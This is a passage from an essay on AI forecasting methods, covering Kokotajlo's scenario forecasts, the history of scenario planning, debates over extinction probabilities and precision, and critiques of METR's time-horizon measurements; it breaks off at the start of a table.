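Kokotajlo's evidence that the method can predict events is *What 2026 looks like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He had meant to go on until the story reached extinction, utopia or something comparable, but he stopped at 2026, and *AI 2027* is in effect the continuation.

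He got the general course of the technology right. In his story, companies turn text predictors into chatbots, have them write notes to themselves while they work, let them run longer before they answer, and finally sell them as assistants that can act for their users. Training runs in the story cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and the largest real runs that year did cost more than $100 million. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022.

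The least accurate prediction was about propaganda. By 2026 in the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship have split the internet into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Nothing of the kind happened. Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong, though he thinks the real extent of AI propaganda is hard to know. He also expected new factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but most were delayed and the shortage got worse. He thought AI would first match experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and that training on games would then produce useful agents. A good Diplomacy program appeared in 2022, and the agents came from training on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

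So Kokotajlo was much better at predicting AI technology than its effects on society, and *AI 2027* depends heavily on both. His 2021 essay is also a single case, and people hear more about forecasts that turned out well. This bias is probably smaller than usual here, because hardly anyone else wrote a comparably detailed forecast in 2021. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. When Collier asked how much the essay should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead than the essay did, but it depends on correctly predicting more technological changes, including new AI architectures and the automation of research.

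### Scenarios that aren't forecasts

Most professional scenario writers have not been trying to predict the future. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the practice to Herman Kahn, who worked in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. Kahn described alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to show the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes.

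Kahn's reasons for writing scenarios were close to Kokotajlo's. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), he argued that they force analysts to deal with details that are easy to avoid in an abstract discussion. Analysts tend to study no particular set of details because none seems especially worth studying. Yet working through even a few arbitrary cases can help a great deal. But Kahn insisted that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and he warned against writing only the most probable ones, because history keeps producing events that most observers would have found implausible.

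Pierre Wack brought the practice to the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the first of two articles in the *Harvard Business Review*, he rejected forecasts that extend a trend line: "No single 'right' projection can be deduced from past behavior." He wrote that forecasts often work because the world often doesn't change, but that they fail when a company needs them most.

The first four scenarios from Wack's team, in 1971, mostly put numbers on obvious uncertainties, and Shell's managers could not use them. The team then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. Wack's example is that after heavy rain on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict a flood downstream a few days later. For oil, the team compared each exporting country's reserves with the amount of revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a use for much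 more revenue. The countries with the most oil would therefore gain little by pumping more, and might do better to leave it in the ground than to hold money that was losing value.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios. Three had an oil supply crisis and differed in how the world responded. The other three assumed there would be enough oil, to show managers how much would have to go right for that to happen. One of these, nicknamed "three miracles", required large discoveries in every major oil region. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. If there were three such regions and the outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all three would be $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. The scenario also required exporters willing to run down their reserves, and no wars or accidents that interrupted supply.

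Wack's team had put the crisis in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973, when Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. The team estimated that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had been acting on the 1972 scenarios. Early in 1973 the planners had dropped the three comfortable scenarios and told managers that a sharp price rise was certain, though they didn't know when it would come. They also added versions in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. A company can do this without knowing the date if it can estimate the costs of preparing too early and too late.

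Shell's planners made a firm prediction about oil prices, even though Wack refused to put probabilities on scenarios. He thought probabilities made scenarios look too much like the statistical forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. Millett lists other objections: percentages look more precise than they are, the least likely scenario may be the one that most needs attention, and teams that can agree on what is plausible rarely agree on the odds.

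Leaving the odds out doesn't stop readers from supplying their own. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of scenario planning at Shell, found that when the company wrote three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 Shell usually wrote two. Millett, who ran more than 100 scenario projects, thinks that executives tend to focus on the scenarios they like, and that probabilities make them look at likely ones they would rather ignore. Some of Kahn's colleagues at RAND had already developed a way to calculate such probabilities. In a later version, experts give each possible outcome of up to 24 factors a starting probability and judge how each outcome would affect the others. A computer then works out which combinations come up most often.

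The main advantage of a single dated story is that it can turn out to be wrong. A set of scenarios that are all merely plausible is almost impossible to refute, so the people who write one can't build a track record as Kokotajlo has. Such a set is mainly useful for testing a decision against several different futures. *AI 2027* is poorly suited to this because AI progress is extremely fast in both of its endings, which separate only late in 2027. A government that prepared only for those endings would be relying on progress being that fast.

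Other organisations have written sets of AI scenarios for planners. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's GO-Science, combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an explosive rise in AI's abilities. A minister can use such a set to check whether a policy would still make sense if AI stalled, but not to find out how likely a stall is. Kokotajlo regards narrative as a complement to ordinary forecasts with probabilities, and encourages people to make those too.

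### A scenario as a plan

In July 2026 the same group published a scenario called "Plan A", which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each can take the time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead.

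The year in the title therefore means something different from the year in *AI 2027*. If superintelligence arrived in 2031 because governments had ignored the plan, that would not make the recommendation wrong. A critic has to ask whether the two governments could reach such a deal and check each other's compliance, and whether ten more years would make the technology safe. The 2030 date is closer to an ordinary forecast, but it describes what would happen without the plan, so nobody could test it directly if governments followed the plan.

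Writing a plan as a story has some of the same benefits as writing a forecast that way. Plan A has to spell out who agrees to what and when, unlike a general call for an international agreement, so readers can find specific faults in it. One commenter on the announcement objected that the plan assumes American leaders will, by 2028, see AI as a race with China to superintelligence. The commenter also thought it overlooked an obvious alternative, in which the US government takes over the AI companies.

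French planners were already writing stories about what ought to happen when Kahn was developing his scenarios, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. Shell avoided such stories, and it generally avoided pairing a good future with a bad one, reasoning that there is "nothing to learn in heaven" and nobody wants to visit hell. *AI 2027* has one good ending and one bad one, which makes it easy to read the slowdown as the authors' advice. They have given that advice separately, in Plan A.

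## The case against percentages for events without precedent

Wack objected to probabilities because of how managers would read them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise the more basic objection that nobody can justify the percentages people attach to an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for the evidence first, and they think a claimed 10% chance of human extinction from AI deserves the same response.

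These critics largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability. They don't mind researchers or companies forecasting extinction, but they object to governments acting on the forecasts. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may not believe the forecast, and it owes them an explanation they can examine.

### Where a percentage can come from

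Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgement.

A car insurer estimates risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to classify. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose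 control of it. Statistics on AI itself don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend in deaths caused by AI would describe today's systems, not the future ones people are worried about.

A theory can make up for a lack of precedent, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain. But estimates of the brain's computation are guesses, and the assumption has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

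That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median was 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models of catastrophe in the participants' written reasons, only speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

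A gap this large means many of the forecasters are badly wrong, but it doesn't show in which direction. One commenter on the essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

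### When a track record can replace an explanation

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a hunch if the forecaster's earlier hunches were right. Narayanan and Kapoor think past accuracy doesn't justify trusting a forecast of extinction. Calling many elections correctly doesn't give others reason to trust someone's forecasts of alien landings, and nobody will ever score an extinction forecast that comes true. They also argue that it's impossible to tell from a track record whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events.

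They support this last claim with a calculation comparing a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with one who is equally good but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster gets the better score, each would have to answer around a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

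Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions have true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Even fewer are needed in the case Narayanan and Kapoor care about most, in which someone says 1% when the truth is one in a million. A forecaster who says 1% on each of 300 independent questions should expect about three of the events to happen. If none did, that would be strong evidence of exaggeration, because a true chance of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. Exaggeration is therefore detectable when there are enough similar rare events. AI extinction has no such set of events, so this objection depends on the missing reference class.

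Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. A 50% chance of automated coding by 2028 isn't a tiny probability, and observers won't have to wait long to score it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI milestones and accept that skill on past milestones is evidence of skill on future ones, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people had together given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure because the small print defined parity as performance on graduate exams, but they thought this test was too weak to matter for policy.

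So their case is stronger against a percentage on the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* than against one on the year in which AI automates coding. (The ending also needs a long series of events to go a particular way, which makes it less probable for a separate reason.)

### Their own forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also make a prediction. They describe AI today as "normal technology", expect it to remain so, and advise treating it that way. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet, which they class as normal even though both changed the world.

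The prediction relies on how long an invention takes to spread. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention (a language model), the product (a code editor that uses the model), early adoption (people making simple apps with it) and later adaptation, when people adjust to what it can do. Each stage takes time, and testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful. On this view, even a correct date for a month-long time horizon would date only the first stage.

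oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she thinks they move too quickly from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is like earlier technologies". Electricity could not do research into better electricity. If AI can do AI research, a slow start is poor evidence of a slow continuation.

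Calling AI a "normal technology" means choosing a reference class for it. This doesn't contradict the 2024 essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor put no percentage on their outlook and didn't derive it from a frequency. But their outlook is still a forecast, and anyone who plans around it is relying on Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement about which past technologies AI resembles. It is also harder to score than Kokotajlo's forecast because it has no date or number.

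### Knight and Keynes

The economist Frank Knight made a version of this argument in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where he distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A gambler can work out the odds of a dice throw from the shape of the dice, and an insurer can work out the odds of a fire from records of similar buildings. An entrepreneur who starts a new kind of business has neither and must rely on judgement. No insurer can calculate a premium for the venture, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor's three sources of a percentage match Knight's almost exactly.

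John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year. He held that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people can't always even rank them. Suppose someone about to go for a walk sees black clouds but a high barometer. Keynes denied that rain must be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. In 1937 he applied the same doubt to the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes his conclusion about such matters: "We simply do not know." Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as if they had done the calculation.

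### Percentages as betting rates

Keynes's younger colleague Frank Ramsey built a theory of probability around that need to act. In a 1926 essay, he proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets the person would accept. For example, a ticket might pay one dollar if AGI arrives by 2030. Someone equally willing to buy or sell it for 40 cents gives that outcome a probability of 40%. Subjective Bayesians, who interpret probability this way, need no reference class to make sense of the number.

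The bets do have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the same person would also pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI does not arrive by 2030. They would then pay $1.10 for the pair, and since exactly one ticket will pay out, they would lose 10 cents whatever happened. To avoid such losses, their probabilities must obey the usual rules, such as adding up to 100%.

Subjective Bayesians add that people who refuse to give a percentage still act as though they had one. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a retraining scheme that would save $20 billion if AI automated white-collar work before 2028, and nothing otherwise. If money is all that matters, the scheme is worth funding if the chance of that automation is above 5%. A government that turns it down acts as though the chance were no higher than 5%. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can sensibly support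 a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to make it worthwhile.

This is a good argument against refusing to think about probabilities at all, but it doesn't establish a precise percentage. The government's choice shows only whether it puts the chance above or below 5%, and it would make the same decision at 6% as at 60%. The betting argument also can't show that anybody's number is accurate. One person can give AGI by 2030 a 2% chance and another 90%, and both can avoid sure losses if their other bets are consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that such a number can be meaningful, and were asking why anyone else should rely on it. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) nevertheless dismissed their essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian ideas.

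A clearer benefit of numbers is that they reduce misunderstanding. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. But numbers don't always prevent such confusion. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

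### How much information the percentages carry

If percentages expressed only vague feelings, making them less precise would not make them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 questions on world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a given date.

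Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast and checked how much worse it became. When they rounded to three levels, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%, the middle of its band. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table gives the median increase in error across questions.

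| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 equal levels | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 levels (low, medium and high confidence) | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 levels (probably or probably not) | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

Even the untrained volunteers' forecasts became less accurate when rounded to two or three levels, so the precision of their numbers carried information. The forecasts of the superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost far more accuracy. Rounding to two levels increased their errors by an average of 562%, partly because those errors were so small to begin with.

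On average, a superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. Precision mattered most near the ends of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven levels, superforecasters' error rose by an average of 86% for forecasts below 14% or above 86%, but by under 2% for forecasts close to even odds. Separating 2% from 10% is therefore much more useful than separating 48% from 56%.

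These forecasts came an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps in forecasts of events several years away.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. Many old predictions are too vaguely worded to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that even precise ones can be impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant data. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses an unusual set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that were scored in 2022.

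The forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered questions about changes to national borders. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than well-educated generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When the specialists put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against the generalists' 0.092. Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast with distance in time as errors on proliferation.

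Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation is easier to forecast because its causes are better understood. Building a bomb takes a weapons programme, and a forecaster can ask whether a country has one, whether it feels threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could stop it. They admit that they picked slow-moving topics to give forecasters a "sporting chance", so the study shows only that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible.

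### From many questions to one event

All those forecasts about countries and borders had precedents to draw on, because other states had built bombs and other borders had moved. Nuclear war was the closest the study came to an unprecedented event, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the generalists gave it 18%. No such war broke out, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists, 0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better.

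We can't tell from this outcome who was right in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk may have been 5% a year, and the world was lucky, or it may have been a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is $0.95^{25}$, or about 28%, so avoiding one would not have required extraordinary luck.

When an event has no precedent, it is hard to treat a forecaster's general record as proof of skill in predicting it. But the line between unique and repeated events is not sharp. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions the view that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it counts as a repeat depends on how one defines the class. The Good Judgment Project asked about particular elections and weapons tests, and the better forecasters kept doing better.

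AI milestones come in a sequence, so someone who has correctly forecast benchmark scores, time horizons and the spread of coding agents has shown some relevant skill before the question of automated research comes up. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends percentages because they let observers track who has been consistently right about AI progress. The skill may not carry over completely. If AI starts to do most AI research, a cause of progress that was weak in all the earlier cases becomes the main one, and a forecaster who was good at extending the old trends could do badly. The skill is even less likely to carry over to questions about what a superintelligence would want, where forecasters have had almost no feedback. A good record on milestones is therefore a reason to take someone's predicted dates seriously, but only a slight reason to trust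 their estimate of the odds of extinction.

### Giving a range instead

Some philosophers and statisticians accept the betting interpretation but let a person state a range instead of a single price. This view is known as imprecise probability. Someone whose range is 35% to 65% would buy the one-dollar ticket for 35 cents or less, sell it for 65 cents or more, and decline to bet at prices in between. Keynes's walker, unsure what to make of the clouds and the barometer, could give a range like this.

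A range is often enough to make a decision. Someone who gives AI a 35% to 65% chance of automating white-collar work before 2028 should buy the retraining scheme, because the whole range is above the scheme's break-even probability of 5%. If the scheme saved only $2 billion, it would break even at 50%, which is within the range, so the person would need a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

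Friedman and colleagues think a range adds little for this purpose. If the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 35% and 65%, they argue, the range conveys the same expectation as 50%. Defenders of imprecise probability reject the assumption that every figure in the range is equally likely, since a person who could say that would already have a precise probability. They can also cite a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because red and black can't both have a chance below 50%.

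The choice between a range and a single number matters more when the range covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 3.4% and the middle value is 0.1%. Reporting 3.4% gives the best expected score, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". Policymakers who hear only "3.4%" would not learn that two of the forecaster's three possibilities were 0.1% or lower.

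Ranges have a practical drawback too. A wide enough range can never be wrong, so a forecaster can use one to avoid being tested.

In a post published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, Lifland and five colleagues predicted "a 35-65% chance" that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The range could mean that all six were unsure where in it the right number lay, or that their individual estimates ran from 35% to 65%.

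The group tends to give a spread across forecasters. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz is a better example of one person holding a range. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

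Averaging forecasts improved accuracy in Tetlock and colleagues' study, most of all for the 25-year forecasts, because individual errors partly cancelled. If the 35% and the 65% belong to different people, averaging them would cancel less error, because the six work closely together and named the same report from METR as the biggest single influence on their forecasts. If that report is misleading, they will all be wrong in the same direction. The gap between 35% and 65% measures only how far they disagree with one another, so their real uncertainty could be larger.

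The two readings also differ in what anyone could learn at the end of 2027. If the AI has arrived by then, a forecaster who said 65% gets a Brier score of about 0.12, and one who said 35% gets about 0.42. If it hasn't, the scores are reversed. A forecaster who held the whole range and reported its midpoint, 50%, would score 0.25 in either case.

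## Whether the graph measures what the date depends on

Forecasters who agree on little else often start from METR's graph, so a mistake in it could make many of their dates wrong at once. METR could have mismeasured how well AI does on the tasks it tests. Even if the measurements are sound, those tasks could be a poor guide to the work that forecasters expect AI to automate and are trying to date, such as AI research.

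### How METR calculates a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's test has 228 tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. About four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI then attempts the tasks several times without help.

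For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A more able AI has a higher $\alpha$. The value of $\beta$ determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so METR can solve for the horizon:

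$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39, so $t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - 1.39)/\beta}$. A hypothetical AI with $\alpha = 3.54$ and $\beta = 0.6$ has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its chance of success is about 35% on a two-hour task and about 23% on a four-hour task.

The method fits these curves without using release dates, so it doesn't force newer models onto a rising line. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as a real finding about METR's tasks.

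### Too few long tasks

During 2025 the best measured horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five, but METR's original test had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity puzzles. Those failures pulled its 50% horizon below an hour. The result might have been noticeably different with another six tasks of that length.

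Version 1.1 has more long tasks, though METR had to estimate how long most of them take humans. According to METR, the additions lowered the top of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. To set an upper bound on an AI's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and so few remained for Opus 4.6 that its interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein said, as quoted by Understanding AI.

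Running the AI more times on the same tasks doesn't solve this. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. A second attempt usually has the same result as the first, so METR can only learn much more by adding tasks.

The choice of curve also starts to matter when data are thin, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) acknowledges. Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability* that if someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, even though its results have improved. This happens because a single curve has to fit tasks of every length. Perfect results on the short tasks make the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

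### Whether equal steps are equal gains

On METR's axis, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They used item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, to estimate the abilities of 26 AIs and the difficulty of the tasks together. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship take other shapes.

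Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones, but getting from half an hour to five hours takes a much larger improvement. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks they had held back, their curves scored better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures.

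Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are almost the same. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them to minutes. Once rescaled, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's line seems to be a good record of ability on its tasks, but with misleading minute values in the middle of the axis.

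The finding is more troubling for task lengths that nobody has measured. A working month is more than five times as long as METR's longest tasks in version 1.1, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, a month-long horizon would arrive much sooner than the trend line implies, and if it rises steeply, the horizon would arrive later. Forecasters cannot learn which to expect from any test on the existing tasks.

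Lewis argues more generally that no measure of AI ability is an interval scale, one on which a step of one unit always means the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, the improvement between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

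Plotting the logarithm of the horizon avoids that absurdity, but Lewis sees no special reason to treat the logarithm as the true scale either. It rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks solved, with about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. The same results can therefore look like steady gains on an exam or like explosive growth. He suggests that the growth looks explosive because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so an AI that improves steadily will pass tasks whose human times keep multiplying.

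If he is right, the graph can't support the claim that one AI is "twice as capable" as another. This is less of a problem for forecasting dates, because predicting when AI will manage a month-long project requires a threshold and a regular trend, not equal units of ability. However, relabelling the axis changes which trends look straight, and so which extension seems natural.

Lewis's doubts about the speed-up in 2024 bear more directly on dates. METR's test combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones that require many steps in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Steady progress on individual steps could therefore look like a speed-up once the best models had mastered the short tasks, which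 happened at about the time the trend line steepened.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 50 benchmarks into one score, also began rising faster in 2024. Lewis thinks the index may have the same defect, because many new reasoning tests were added just as companies began releasing reasoning models. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. Even if he is right, the faster slope could be the better guide to the next few doublings, since those will also come from long tasks with many steps.

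### How METR got the human times

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times were measured so poorly that the graph is worthless. METR recruited the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 medium-length and long tasks that supplied most of the original data, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, and many came from the same people. It paid the recruits $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so most had little financial reason to hurry. They were also new to the material. On problems from METR's code, METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

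Witkin also worries that some AIs had seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in the larger collection that METR drew on have public solutions, which could be in the training data. An AI could then complete a task by remembering the solution, without being able to work it out.

If he is right about the human times and every one is five times too long, the horizons are also five times too long, which is 2.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would reach any threshold about eight months later than the graph shows. If the times were 18 times too long, the delay would be 15 months. These errors are substantial, but they don't change the slope.

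Witkin answers that nobody can do a ten-second task much faster than ten seconds, while a specialist might finish a "long" task in a small fraction of the recorded time. Correcting the times would then shorten the long tasks most and flatten the line. If the times are right for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for 16-hour ones, an apparent rise from one minute to 16 hours, or 9.9 doublings, is really a rise of 6.6 doublings, and a measured doubling time of four months should be six.

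But one piece of his own evidence suggests the opposite. METR watched recordings of its engineers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks more than long ones, so removing it would make the line steeper.

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, defended the slope in a January 2026 note for METR. He argued that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so if the longest times are double what they should be, that accounts for only one of the 13. He accepts much of the rest of the criticism, and says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half.

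His defence works best for the long-run trend. From the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, METR's estimates rise from 3.5 minutes to 320 minutes, only six and a half doublings. Over that range, the same twofold error would make the true doubling time about 18% longer than the measured one, compared with about 8% over the full range. Many forecasters now extend the recent slope, which is where most of the guessed human times are. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that bad guesses about long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

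The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler barely changed the doubling time, but it gives the best estimate of how much these problems affect the horizons themselves. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR discards failed human attempts, though a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

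| Problem | Effect on the horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
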